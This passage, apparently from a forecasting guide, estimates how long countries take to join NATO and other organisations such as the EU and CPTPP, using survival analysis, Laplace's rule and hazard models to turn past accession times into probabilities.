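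Bećirović made a similar prediction earlier, in March 2026, when he said he expected an invitation. But the allies' Ankara declaration that July mentioned neither Bosnia nor enlargement, as Mušanović (2026) pointed out in *Bećirovićeve iluzije razotkrivene*. The 2022 and 2024 summit declarations had named Bosnia, but the 2025 declaration from The Hague had not.

NATO officials are more cautious. Brigadier General James C. Fowler, who commands NATO's headquarters in Sarajevo, said in June 2026 that membership depended on criteria and progress, not preset deadlines, according to Dnevni avaz's *Džejms Si Fauler* (2026). Brkić himself told reporters in October that NATO wanted Bosnia to spend more on defence, on which it spends about 1% of GDP. NATO members have agreed to raise their defence-related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035.

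### New applicants and pending protocols

No signed protocol appears to be waiting for ratification in December 2026, and no European state appears to have applied since Ukraine. Kosovo says it wants to join, but Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain do not recognise it as a state, and Article 10 allows the allies to invite only states. Counting Kosovo as a declared candidate would lower the share of candidates that have joined from 84% to 80%.

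The list of declared candidates can miss the next member. On 4 February 2022, Good Judgment Open opened the question *Between 4 February 2022 and 31 December 2022, will a country formally* (2022), on whether any country would advance in NATO's accession process that year. The site would have counted an invitation to the MAP or to an intensified dialogue. The obvious countries to watch were Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine. The question closed as "yes" on 29 June, the day the allies invited Finland and Sweden, neither of which had applied when it opened.

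A forecaster estimating whether *any* country will join or receive an invitation should therefore add some probability for countries that aren't yet candidates, but only a little if the deadline is short. Finland and Sweden moved as fast as they did because Russia had invaded a neighbour and they had already worked with NATO for decades.

### How long candidates have waited

The next table measures each country's wait for membership from the date it was offered a place in the MAP. Ukraine and Georgia never received that offer, so their count starts in April 2008, when the allies instead promised them membership. A plus sign marks countries that are still waiting.

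| Country | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries of the 2004 round | April 1999 | March 2004 | 4.9 |
| Croatia | May 2002 | April 2009 | 6.9 |
| Montenegro | December 2009 | June 2017 | 7.5 |
| Albania | April 1999 | April 2009 | 9.9 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | April 2010 | – | 16.6+ |
| Ukraine, Georgia | April 2008 | – | 18.7+ |
| North Macedonia | April 1999 | March 2020 | 20.9 |

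North Macedonia's long wait shows why repeated promises are little help in predicting when a country will join. The allies restated their conditional promise of 2008 at later summits, according to NATO's *Relations with the Republic of North Macedonia (Archived)* (2020), but the dispute with Greece lasted until 2018.

The eleven countries that joined took an average of 7.3 years. Including the three still waiting, the average is already 9.6 years, and it will keep rising until they join.

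This error would have misled a forecaster in April 2010, when NATO offered Bosnia a MAP. Nine MAP countries had joined by then, after an average of 5.7 years, which suggested Bosnia would join around the start of 2016. The average left out Macedonia, which had already waited eleven years.

### A Kaplan–Meier calculation

Bosnia, Georgia and Ukraine are censored cases, meaning that their total waiting time is unknown but longer than the time elapsed so far. Dropping them from the data would leave out the slowest candidates. Treating 5 December 2026 as the end of their wait would wrongly count them as having joined that day.

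Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a standard solution in 1958. Their method goes through the waiting times in order and asks, each time a country joins, what share of the countries still under observation at that point went on waiting. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated chance of still being outside NATO after a given time:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here d is the number of countries that joined after a particular wait, and n is the number that had waited at least that long. The product includes every joining time up to t. A censored country counts in n only up to the length of its wait so far.

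| Years waited | Still waiting just before (n) | Joined (d) | Share that went on waiting | Estimated share still outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 14 | 7 | 7/14 | 50% |
| 6.9 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 43% |
| 7.5 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 36% |
| 9.9 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 29% |
| 20.9 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

An estimated 71% of candidates join within ten years. Leaving out the three that have not joined raises the apparent chance to 91%, or ten of eleven.

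The gap widens if the seven countries of the 2004 round count as one observation. Four of the five completed accessions, or 80%, then took no more than ten years. Including the three that are still waiting lowers the share to four of eight, or 50%.

The last row of the table is worthless as a forecast. It implies that every candidate joins within 21 years, but it rests on North Macedonia alone, the only country observed for that long. If the count for Ukraine, Georgia, Montenegro and Bosnia started with their intensified dialogues, Ukraine would have waited 21.6 years, and the final estimate would be 14% still outside instead of none. The estimates up to ten years are steadier, but they also rest on very few countries.

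So far the method has given the same ten-year figure as dividing ten by fourteen, because all three waiting countries have waited more than ten years. The two figures can differ when a country has waited less than that. Suppose Bosnia's count starts in December 2018, when the allies agreed to accept its first programme. Bosnia has then waited eight years, and nobody knows whether it will join within ten. It stays in the calculation for the first three rows, so its eight years without joining still count. It drops out before the fourth row, where n falls from five to four, because the method doesn't assume anything about its next two years. The ten-year estimate becomes 73%.

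### Slow progress and the end of a candidacy

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that countries still waiting have the same prospects as other countries had after waiting as long. That is doubtful here because the candidates with fewer obstacles joined first, while the three that remain have Russian troops on their territory or a domestic veto. Their chances are probably worse than those in the table.

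The assumption fails completely when a candidacy ends. If an analyst had treated Ukraine as censored and removed it from the count in July 2010, when its parliament adopted non-alignment, the first row would start with thirteen countries instead of fourteen. The estimated share joining within ten years would then rise from 71% to 77% because a candidate gave up, even though no country joined any faster.

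Statisticians treat such an event as a competing outcome, meaning one that prevents the event of interest. The country stays in the count as one that did not join. Even this is imperfect for accession, because a candidacy can resume, as Ukraine's did after four years. In 1997 the allies invited three of Slovakia's neighbours but passed over Slovakia, largely because of Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar's authoritarian style of government. Mečiar lost power the following year, and Slovakia joined in 2004.

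Of the three current candidates, Bosnia comes closest to making slow progress. Its officials keep working through the programme, but could do so for many years without an invitation. A change of position in Republika Srpska, or a change in how the state makes decisions, would be a much stronger sign of a coming invitation than the percentage of reforms completed.

Georgia's candidacy is closer to ending. The Georgian Dream government has not formally withdrawn it, but its relations with the alliance have deteriorated for reasons that time alone will not fix. A new government could reverse this, as one did in Slovakia, so forecasting Georgia's accession mostly means forecasting Georgian politics. Even a pro-NATO government would face the allies' reluctance to admit a country partly under Russian occupation.

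A peace treaty could end Ukraine's candidacy in a single day. A clause barring membership would be harder to undo than the 2010 law, because Ukraine's parliament could repeal that law on its own, while Russia would be a party to the treaty. A treaty could also open the way to an invitation, as the November proposal would have done. The 18.7 years Ukraine has waited are almost no help in predicting which of these will happen, so a forecaster should estimate the chance of each kind of settlement and work out the timing of membership only for those that allow it.

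## How long other organisations take to admit members

Ukraine is much closer to joining the European Union than to joining NATO. By 13 October 2026 it had opened 24 of the 33 chapters, or policy areas, that an EU candidate must negotiate, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026). NATO had not invited it to join. The two organisations share 23 members but admit countries under different rules, and those rules strongly affect which stage takes longest and how early the accession date can be known.

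### The EU's path from application to treaty

A country starts the process of joining the EU by submitting a formal application. NATO has no such step, so "time from application" is a usable measure for the EU but not for NATO. The member governments then decide whether to make the country a candidate and when to open negotiations. During negotiations, the country shows, chapter by chapter, that it has adopted EU law in areas such as taxation and food safety. Once the members have closed every chapter, the two sides draft an accession treaty. The European Parliament must consent to the treaty, the governments sign it, and then every member and the candidate must ratify it.

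EU members must agree unanimously at every stage, including to open and close each negotiating chapter, so a government that objects to a candidate has dozens of chances to stop it, compared with two in NATO.

A plus sign in the table marks countries that were still outside the EU on 5 December 2026.

| Country | Application | Talks opened | Membership | Years from application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
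| Finland | 18 Mar 1992 | 1 Feb 1993 | 1 Jan 1995 | 2.8 |
| Sweden | 1 Jul 1991 | 1 Feb 1993 | 1 Jan 1995 | 3.5 |
| Ten countries of 2004 | Jul 1990 to Jun 1996 | Mar 1998 or Feb 2000 | 1 May 2004 | 7.9 to 13.8 |
| Croatia | 21 Feb 2003 | 3 Oct 2005 | 1 Jul 2013 | 10.4 |
| Ukraine, Moldova | Feb and Mar 2022 | 25 Jun 2024 | – | 4.8+ |
| Albania | Apr 2009 | Jul 2022 | – | 17.6+ |
| Montenegro | Dec 2008 | Jun 2012 | – | 18.0+ |
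| Türkiye | 14 Apr 1987 | 3 Oct 2005 | – | 39.6+ |

Finland and Sweden joined the EU quickly because they had already adopted much of its law through the European Economic Area, which extended the single market to several non-members in 1994. The former communist countries that joined in 2004 had to rewrite most of their own laws. Preparation matters less in NATO, where Sweden was as ready as Finland but joined eleven months later.

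EU candidate status is a poor guide to when a country will join. Ukraine received it 115 days after applying, Croatia after sixteen months and Türkiye after more than twelve years. North Macedonia has been a candidate since 2005 but has not opened any negotiating chapters.

The EU opened talks with Croatia and Türkiye on the same day in 2005. Croatia finished its talks on 30 June 2011, a week after EU leaders called for them to end that month, according to the Wikipedia article *Treaty of Accession 2011*. Türkiye has provisionally closed one negotiating chapter. The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that the causes of a standstill in Türkiye's talks dating from 2018 had not been addressed. A 2005 forecast that gave both countries the same chance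 of joining because they were at the same stage would have been badly wrong about one of them.

### When one member blocks a candidate

The EU has had several hold-ups, in addition to the two long ones in NATO's record. The table lists four well-known cases and the time until talks moved again.

| Blocking member | Candidate | Block began | Time until talks moved | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
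| France | United Kingdom | January 1963 | 7.5 years | President Charles de Gaulle left office |
| Slovenia | Croatia | December 2008 | About 9 months | A compromise over the border dispute |
| Bulgaria | North Macedonia | November 2020 | 6 years so far | – |
| Hungary | Ukraine | June 2024 | 2 years | A new Hungarian government |

Slovenia objected over the same border dispute that led a small party to petition against Croatia's NATO membership in 2009. Bulgaria partly lifted its block in 2022, on condition that North Macedonia add its Bulgarian minority to the constitution, but the country has not done so.

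Hungary's block on the EU talks resembles its delay of Sweden's NATO accession, because in both cases the candidate could do little to end it. The EU formally opened talks with Ukraine and Moldova in June 2024 but opened no chapters for two years. Jozwiak's *With EU Door Finally Open, Ukraine And Moldova Look To Race* credits the election of a new government in Hungary with removing the last obstacle, and dates the opening of talks to 15 June 2026. Either date could reasonably count as the start, so a question about when talks "open" needs to define the word.

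In two of the three cases that ended, the blocking country had changed its leader, as Greece had before it settled the name dispute with Macedonia. The four cases were chosen because they are well known, and short disputes attract little attention, so they probably overstate how long a typical block lasts. Even so, they suggest that forecasters should follow elections in the blocking country as closely as reforms in the candidate.

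### Treaties with the date written in

An EU accession treaty sets the date of membership in advance, unlike a NATO protocol. Croatia's treaty was to take effect on 1 July 2013 if all ratifications had arrived by then, according to the summary on Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. The Council of the EU's *Accession treaty with Croatia signed today* (2011) gave the same date on the day of signing, 570 days earlier.

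The EU and its predecessor have concluded seven accession treaties, and all seven took effect on the planned day.

| New members | Treaty signed | Membership | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Ireland, United Kingdom | 22 Jan 1972 | 1 Jan 1973 | 345 |
| Greece | 28 May 1979 | 1 Jan 1981 | 584 |
| Portugal, Spain | 12 Jun 1985 | 1 Jan 1986 | 203 |
| Austria, Finland, Sweden | 24 Jun 1994 | 1 Jan 1995 | 191 |
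| Ten countries of 2004 | 16 Apr 2003 | 1 May 2004 | 381 |
| Bulgaria, Romania | 25 Apr 2005 | 1 Jan 2007 | 616 |
| Croatia | 9 Dec 2011 | 1 Jul 2013 | 570 |

The EU median is 381 days, one day less than NATO's median from signature to membership since 1997. The match is a coincidence, because the EU figure depends on how much time the negotiators chose to leave, while NATO's depends on how long the slowest ally took to ratify.

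A fixed accession date may also change how a reluctant member behaves. Slovenia threatened not to ratify Croatia's EU accession treaty because of a dispute over savings in a failed Yugoslav-era bank. The two governments settled in March 2013, and Slovenia's parliament approved the treaty on 2 April, three months before the deadline. Türkiye and Hungary had no such deadline for ratifying Sweden's accession to NATO.

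Norway signed accession treaties in 1972 and 1994 but did not join, because its voters rejected membership in referendums. The other countries that signed joined without it, as the treaties allowed. Counting Norway twice, 24 countries have signed and 22 have joined, so 8% of signatures did not lead to membership. No existing member has ever refused to ratify a signed accession treaty.

### Where the leading candidates stand in late 2026

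Montenegro is the furthest along. It had provisionally closed 25 of 33 chapters by 19 November, nine of them since Ireland took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). The other sixteen had taken fourteen years. Extrapolating from that pace would have predicted at most one more closure in 2026, so a long-run average predicts poorly once the members decide to move faster.

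The EU can reopen a provisionally closed chapter until the whole package is complete. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, called the goal of closing all 33 chapters by the end of the year realistic. On 2 December, more chapters had yet to be closed, according to The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026).

Radio Evropa e Lirë reported in *Mali i Zi mund ta nënshkruajë marrëveshjen e anëtarësimit në BE* that a draft Commission roadmap had Montenegro and the EU finishing the treaty text in spring 2027 and signing it by the summer, possibly in June. The Commission stressed that the dates were not final. The gap of about six months between the end of talks and the signing is plausible, since it took 162 days for Croatia and 124 days for the 2004 group.

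Montenegro's EU minister, Maida Gorčević, expects membership in 2028, according to Euronews' *Montenegro rejects ‘second-class’ EU membership* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, has spoken of a "28th by 28", meaning a 28th member by 2028. If the accession treaty is signed on schedule in June 2027, eighteen or nineteen months would remain until the end of 2028. Four of the seven earlier treaties took less than thirteen months from signing to membership, so the target would be feasible.

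Montenegro's accession could still be delayed. Croatia, as an EU member, can block the closing of negotiating chapters, and Gorčević promised to resolve Montenegro's disputes with it. The timetable also provides for monitoring and a possible postponement of membership, according to Palokaj's *EKSKLUZIVNO Evo kada Crna Gora potpisuje pristupni ugovor s Europskom unijom!* (2026). The treaty with Bulgaria and Romania had a similar clause allowing a one-year delay, which the EU never used.

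France is a less obvious risk. Its constitution requires a referendum on new accession treaties unless three fifths of each chamber of parliament vote to avoid one. Croatia's treaty was exempt because EU leaders had agreed before the rule's cut-off date to open its talks, so Montenegro's would be the first treaty the rule applies to. France also elects a new president in April 2027, shortly before the planned signing.

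The other three leading candidates are years behind Montenegro on the remaining work. By the Commission's November report, Albania had opened its last cluster, or group of chapters, and met the interim rule-of-law conditions required before a candidate can close other chapters. Moldova and Ukraine had each opened four clusters and met the conditions for opening the rest. Opening a chapter only begins the work on it. Montenegro had opened all of its chapters by mid-2020 and was still closing them more than six years later.

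### Britain and the Pacific trade pact

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade pact that eleven countries around the Pacific signed in 2018, and Britain was the first other country to join. The table's dates up to the end of talks come from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Protocol on the Accession of the United Kingdom*. The later dates come from *CPTPP*, an entry in the World Trade Organization's database of trade agreements.

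| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Britain asks to open talks | 1 Feb 2021 | – |
| Members agree to start | 2 Jun 2021 | 121 |
| Talks end in substance | 31 Mar 2023 | 667 |
| Britain and the members sign the protocol | 16 Jul 2023 | 107 |
| Protocol takes effect with eight members | 15 Dec 2024 | 518 |
| Protocol takes effect with Australia | 24 Dec 2024 | 9 |
| Protocol takes effect with Mexico | 22 Jun 2026 | 545 |
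| Protocol takes effect with Canada | 1 Sep 2026 | 71 |

Britain's protocol could take effect in two ways. If Britain and all eleven members ratified it, it would take effect 60 days later. Once fifteen months had passed since signature, ratification by Britain and any six members would be enough, again after 60 days. In that case, the protocol would apply only between Britain and the members that had ratified it, according to a UK government policy paper.

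This rule let forecasters work out the date in advance. Peru became the sixth member to ratify in the summer of 2024. On 2 September Britain's trade policy minister, Douglas Alexander, told Parliament in the statement *UK Accession to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2024) that the pact would take effect for Britain by 15 December. The fifteen months ended on 16 October, and 60 days later was 15 December. Further ratifications could not have delayed that date, and could have brought it forward only if all five remaining members had ratified within weeks.

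If the CPTPP had used NATO's rule that every member must ratify, Britain would have had to wait for Canada and would have joined on 1 September 2026, 1,143 days after signature instead of 518. The actual delay might have been shorter, because Mexico and Canada would have come under more pressure if they had been keeping Britain out. It might also have been longer, because members could have used the power to keep Britain out as leverage. Britain and Canada were already in dispute over cheese and beef, and Britain had suspended their separate trade talks in January 2024.

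The number of members that must ratify makes a large difference, because under the six-member rule the slowest five cannot cause a delay. Eight of the eleven members, or about 70%, had ratified within fifteen months of signature. If each member has a 70% chance of ratifying in that time, independently of the others, the chance that all eleven do so is 2%, and the chance that at least six do is 92%.

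A CPTPP accession has also failed just before signature. On 28 October 2026 Costa Rica's president, Laura Fernández, dismissed her trade minister and ordered the accession shelved, according to The Rio Times' *Costa Rica Fires Minister Over Pacific Pact* (2026). Her government wrote to tell the twelve members that it would not sign the protocol, according to La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*. At least eight other countries want to join. Uruguay is negotiating, and China, Taiwan, Ecuador and Ukraine are among those that have applied, according to La Nación's *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan*. China and Taiwan applied within a week of each other in September 2021 and have now waited longer than Britain's whole accession took.

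### Organisations that admit members at summits

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) admits a country when its leaders agree by consensus and the country signs an instrument of accession to the group's charter. No national parliament has to ratify the admission. Timor-Leste still waited more than fourteen years. It applied in March 2011, and the leaders agreed in principle in November 2022 and admitted it on 26 October 2025. Several members had doubted whether such a small, poor country could staff the hundreds of ASEAN meetings held each year. Accession can therefore be slow even without ratification if the members are unsure that they want the candidate.

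Countries seeking to join the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping led by China and Russia, face a long and unpredictable wait for approval to begin accession, followed by a regular accession process. Iran applied in 2008, but the organisation's rules barred countries under UN sanctions. After the UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in 2016, Tajikistan still objected. The leaders agreed to begin Iran's accession in September 2021. Iran signed a memorandum of obligations at the 2022 summit and became a member at the July 2023 summit.

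India and Pakistan took 23 months from the same decision to membership, and Iran and Belarus each took between 21 and 22 months. These intervals are more alike than any in NATO's record because the steps follow the annual summits. A forecaster who knows the dates of the next two summits can estimate quite well when the process will end, but only after the leaders have decided to start it.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has no founding treaty for new members to ratify. At their summit in Johannesburg on 24 August 2023, its leaders invited six countries to join on 1 January 2024, 130 days later. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined on that date. Argentina's newly elected president, Javier Milei, declined the invitation three days before it was due to take effect. Saudi Arabia neither clearly accepted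 nor refused, and more than a year later observers still disagreed about whether it was a member. Because new members don't deposit a document, a forecasting question about BRICS needs to specify whose announcement counts.

### New military alliances

The main dataset on the wider history of alliances is Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP), which the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues built from the texts of alliance treaties signed since 1815. It is useful for comparing what allies promise one another, but it can't show how often negotiations fail, because it leaves out talks that produced no treaty.

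How quickly a pact takes effect depends mostly on whether it needs ratification. Britain and Poland's alliance took effect when they signed it on 25 August 1939. Treaties that need ratification take months. Between 1947 and 1960 the United States signed seven collective defence treaties, with Latin America; the North Atlantic countries; the Philippines; Australia and New Zealand; South Korea; a group of states in Southeast Asia; and Japan. They took between 142 and 458 days to enter into force, with a median of 241.

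The number of parties accounts for little of that range. The North Atlantic Treaty had twelve signatories and was the fastest. The pact with South Korea involved only two governments but took 412 days, because they delayed exchanging ratifications until they had agreed on American aid and the command of South Korean troops.

Signed alliances can also never take effect. In June 1919 the United States and Britain signed treaties promising to defend France against German aggression. The US Senate never voted on the American treaty, and the British treaty lapsed because it depended on American ratification.

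Paul Poast's *Arguing about Alliances* (2019) covers European alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, including the failed ones that ATOP leaves out. Poast traces failure mainly to incompatible war plans and to at least one party having an attractive alternative to a deal. Both were present in the summer of 1939, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union could not agree on how Soviet troops would cross Poland, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead.

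Any failure rate from such data depends heavily on which contacts count as negotiations, since governments often sound each other out in secret and leave few records. The rate would also be far too high for a country that NATO has already invited, since no invited country's bid has failed.

### Which cases to use for a NATO question

The table matches each kind of case to the part of a NATO forecast that it can inform.

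| Source of cases | What fixes the date of membership | Use in a NATO forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A date in the treaty | Risk of failure after signature; length of political blocks |
| CPTPP | A formula, after six ratifications | How far the last members lag behind the rest |
| ASEAN, Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | A summit decision | Almost none |
| BRICS | A date in the invitation | None |
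| New military alliances | The treaty's own rule | Reasons why talks fail before an invitation |

None of these cases belongs in the reference class for the number of days between signature and entry into force, because only NATO requires every member to ratify and sets no deadline. Adding the seven EU treaties to NATO's seven recent rounds would double the sample but barely change the median, so the estimate would look more certain without being more accurate.

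EU treaties are more useful for estimating whether a signed accession will fail. Of 44 signed accessions, 20 to NATO and 24 to the EU, two failed, or just under 5%. Norwegian voters rejected membership both times, so the risk should be higher for a candidate that plans a referendum and lower for one whose parliament decides. Candidates have held 17 referendums on joining the EU, and voters rejected membership in two of them, or 12%. Sweden's 1994 referendum passed with only 52% in favour.

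When a member holds out against a candidate, the EU's past blocks are useful evidence alongside NATO's two serious episodes. The EU blocks lasted from nine months to more than seven years, which supports a wide forecast range. However, an EU member can block a candidate at many points in the talks, so it gives up less by relenting once than a NATO ally does by depositing its ratification of an accession protocol.

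EU applications also give a rough check on the accession rate for countries that NATO has not invited. Of the 36 countries that have applied to join the EU or its predecessor, 22 (61%) have become members. That is well below the 84% of declared NATO candidates that have joined since the Cold War. The EU applicants include Morocco, which the members turned down in 1987, and countries such as Norway and Switzerland that halted their own bids. A list of applicants includes such cases more reliably than a list of countries known for wanting to join NATO, so the 84% is probably somewhat too high.

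## Turning past durations into a probability

Suppose the allies sign an accession protocol for a country on 5 December 2026, and the question is whether it will have joined by 5 December 2027, 365 days later. This hypothetical question is the simplest one about accession that a forecaster is likely to face, because the allies have already decided they want the country and there are records of how long the remaining steps took in past accessions.

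### Counting cases

Four of the seven protocols since 1997 took effect within 365 days, but only Albania and Croatia, which joined together, and Finland became members in that time. The 2004 group missed the 365-day mark by four days and the 1999 group by 86.

The plain shares are 57% for entry into force and 29% for membership. Plain shares are unreliable when there are few cases, because three successes out of three would give 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, is the usual correction. If an event happened in k of n past cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at

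(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before any cases are observed. It then weights each rate by how likely the observed cases would be at that rate, and takes the average. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. In the example, it gives 5/9, or 56%, for entry into force and 3/9, or 33%, for membership.

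| Reference class | In force within 365 days | Laplace | Members within 365 days | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rounds since 1997 | 4 of 7 | 56% | 2 of 7 | 33% |
| All ten rounds | 7 of 10 | 67% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Sixteen countries since 1997 | 13 of 16 | 78% | 3 of 16 | 22% |

The six estimates range from 22% to 78%, and all are calculated correctly. Adding the Cold War rounds raises the probabilities of both entry into force and membership, because all three rounds were fast. Counting countries instead of rounds widens the gap between the two probabilities, because the seven countries that joined in 2004 count as seven successes for entry into force and seven failures for membership.

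The seven rounds are the best of these classes, for the reasons given earlier, but they leave a choice between 56% and 33%. Much of that gap comes from where the deadline falls. Moving it from day 365 to day 385 would add the 2004 group and Montenegro to the successes and raise the membership figure from 33% to 56%, even though nothing about ratification changes that much in twenty days.

A smooth curve avoids the jumps. The lognormal distribution, a bell curve fitted to the logarithms of the durations, is a common choice because delays can run much further above the typical value than below it. Fitted to the seven rounds, it gives a 51% chance of entry into force by day 365 and a 44% chance of membership, which narrows the gap between the two from 22 percentage points to seven.

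The rest of the gap depends on the candidate. Only groups of three or more have waited longer than eight days after their protocols took effect, so a single country's figure should be close to the one for entry into force. About 50% is a reasonable but rough starting point for the example. Even if the seven rounds were independent draws from an unchanging process, two successes in seven would leave an 80% chance that the true rate was anywhere between 15% and 54%.

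### Updating as the days pass

A forecast made at signature goes out of date. If T is the total time a round takes, t the time that has already passed and s the time left, the forecaster needs

P(T ≤ t + s | T > t)

which is the chance that the round finishes within the next s days, given that it hasn't finished yet. To estimate it, drop the past rounds that had already finished by day t and count how many of the rest finished by day t + s.

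In the example, day 300 is 1 October 2027, and 65 days remain before the deadline. Five of the seven rounds were still unfinished on day 300. None of the five reached membership by day 365, but three had by day 450. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of 1/7 (14%) for the original deadline and 4/7 (57%) for one 85 days later. For entry into force, two of the five had finished by day 365 and four by day 450, which gives 43% and 71%.

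The next table shows how the membership forecast changes through the year. The last column also starts at 33% but is based on the country having the same chance of joining each day until it joins.

| Day of forecast | Rounds not yet members | Of these, members by day 365 | Laplace | Same chance every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 7 | 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 200 | 7 | 2 | 33% | 17% |
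| 300 | 5 | 0 | 14% | 7% |

Analysts of prediction markets often use a constant daily chance of an event as a baseline. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a framework for detecting inside information in market prices, applies this baseline to questions about whether an event will happen by a deadline, and calls it a deliberately weak assumption. With this baseline, the forecast falls every day that nothing happens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, describes prices on the prediction market Polymarket drifting down in this way, even before events that eventually happened.

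For accession, it is a mistake to lower the forecast steadily during the first eight months. No round since 1997 reached membership before day 266, so none of the successful countries had joined by day 200 either, and a forecaster has no reason to halve the estimate by then. After about day 270, further waiting is informative, and the forecast should fall quickly.

By day 300, 82% of the time has passed. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs AI forecasters, as a rule of thumb, to doubt that an event will happen on time if 80% of the expected period has passed without recent news that it is near. The 14% is consistent with that advice, though it is probably a little low because it comes from five cases and a sharp cut-off. The lognormal curve gives 30%.

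The list of allies that have not yet deposited is a better guide than either number. The table shows the four rounds since 2000 that were unfinished on day 300, with counts from the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Round | Allies still to deposit on day 300 | Further days until the protocol took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 round | 6 of 19 | 38 |
| Montenegro | 8 of 28 | 78 |
| North Macedonia | 3 of 29 | 107 |
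| Sweden | 2 of 31 | 311 |

The rounds with the fewest allies left took the longest to finish. Four cases prove little, but the pattern has a sensible explanation. When eight allies are late, most are probably working through an ordinary parliamentary calendar. When only two or three are left after 300 days, each is more likely to have a particular reason for the delay, such as Spain's repeated elections or Türkiye's demands. Having few allies left is therefore a poor reason to raise a forecast late in a round.

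### When a case outlasts the record

Counting past cases stops working once a country has waited longer than any of them. Suppose the country in the example is still outside the alliance 700 days after signature, and we want to forecast whether it will join within the next 180 days. No earlier round lasted 700 days, so there are no cases left to count.

The forecaster now has to make an assumption about the hazard rate, the chance that the wait ends in the next period given that it has not ended yet. The Weibull distribution, a standard model of waiting times, allows this rate to rise, fall or stay constant. *Quantitative and empirical demonstration of the Matthew effect* (2008), a study of how long careers last, gives the Weibull hazard as proportional to T^(γ − 1), where T is the time elapsed. The hazard is constant if γ is 1, rises with time if γ is above 1, and falls if γ is below 1.

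Ordinary ratification has a rising hazard, because each completed step brings the end nearer. No protocol since 1997 took effect within 250 days of signing. Two of the seven did in the next 50 days, two of the remaining five in the 65 days after that, and two of the remaining three by day 450. Sweden, the last one, broke the pattern by waiting another 161 days. A country still outside on day 700 has almost certainly left the ordinary process, so its hazard is better modelled as constant or falling.

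With a constant hazard the past wait is irrelevant. Its level can come from the two recent hold-ups. After every ally except Türkiye and Hungary had deposited, Finland waited another 172 days and Sweden another 510. That makes two endings in 682 days, or one per 341 days on average. The chance of an ending in the next 180 days is then

1 − e^(−180/341) ≈ 41%

and it would be the same 41% after 1,400 days.

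If the hazard falls over time, the longer a country has waited, the longer it is likely to keep waiting. A common heuristic is that something that has lasted X years will last about another X. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* derives this from Laplace's rule, which implies a 50% chance that the wait will continue for at least as long again. After t days of waiting, the chance of still waiting s days later is t / (t + s). With 700 days waited and 180 to go, that is 700/880, which leaves about a 20% chance of joining within the 180 days.

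The heuristic gives a different answer if "about another X" means the average remaining wait instead of the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which studies how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the expected remaining time is proportional to the time already elapsed. If the two are equal, the chance of still waiting after another 180 days is (700/880)², or about 63%, so the chance of joining within that time is 37%.

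| Assumption | Chance of joining in the next 180 days, from day 700 | From day 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, one ending per 341 days | 41% | 41% |
| Falling hazard, even chance of waiting as long again | 20% | 11% |
| Falling hazard, average remaining wait equals the elapsed wait | 37% | 21% |

A falling hazard is the better default for a hold-up. Easily settled disputes end early, so those that last two years are mostly hard ones, like the dispute over Macedonia's name. The forecast on day 700 should therefore be around 30%, and should fall as the wait continues. This holds only while nothing changes. Hungary voted on Sweden within weeks of Türkiye, and once Türkiye had voted, a forecast based only on elapsed time would have been far too low.

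The choice of starting date affects the probability less than the choice of hazard does. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* advises starting when the event first became reasonably likely, and averaging over several starting dates if that is unclear. Counting from day 101 of the 2022 round, when only the holdouts were left, would raise the probability from 20% to 23%.

### Mixing ordinary procedure with a holdout

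Pooling different kinds of event can produce a falling hazard even when no single case has one. Nechepurenko fitted waiting times to 57 Polymarket questions and found that a Weibull curve matched them but a constant hazard did not. In the largest category, formal decisions by regulators, the constant hazard fitted better, so the changing hazard came at least partly from pooling. A companion paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), reports the same problem within regulators' decisions, where a single rate fitted to both quick announcements and slow formal procedures matched neither.

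NATO ratifications have the same structure, so it makes sense to model the two processes separately and combine them. Let h be the chance that some ally withholds approval for political reasons. The forecast for the example has three inputs.

- **The ordinary process.** In the five rounds from 1997 to 2019 the allies took 353, 338, 264, 378 and 407 days. In 2022 the allies that weren't bargaining took 101 days. Four of these six cases fit within 365 days, which gives 5/8, or 62.5%.
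- **The hold-up.** Seven blocks described earlier can serve as cases, three in NATO (over North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden) and four in the EU. Only those over Finland in NATO and Croatia in the EU ended within a year. Two of seven gives 3/9, or 33%.
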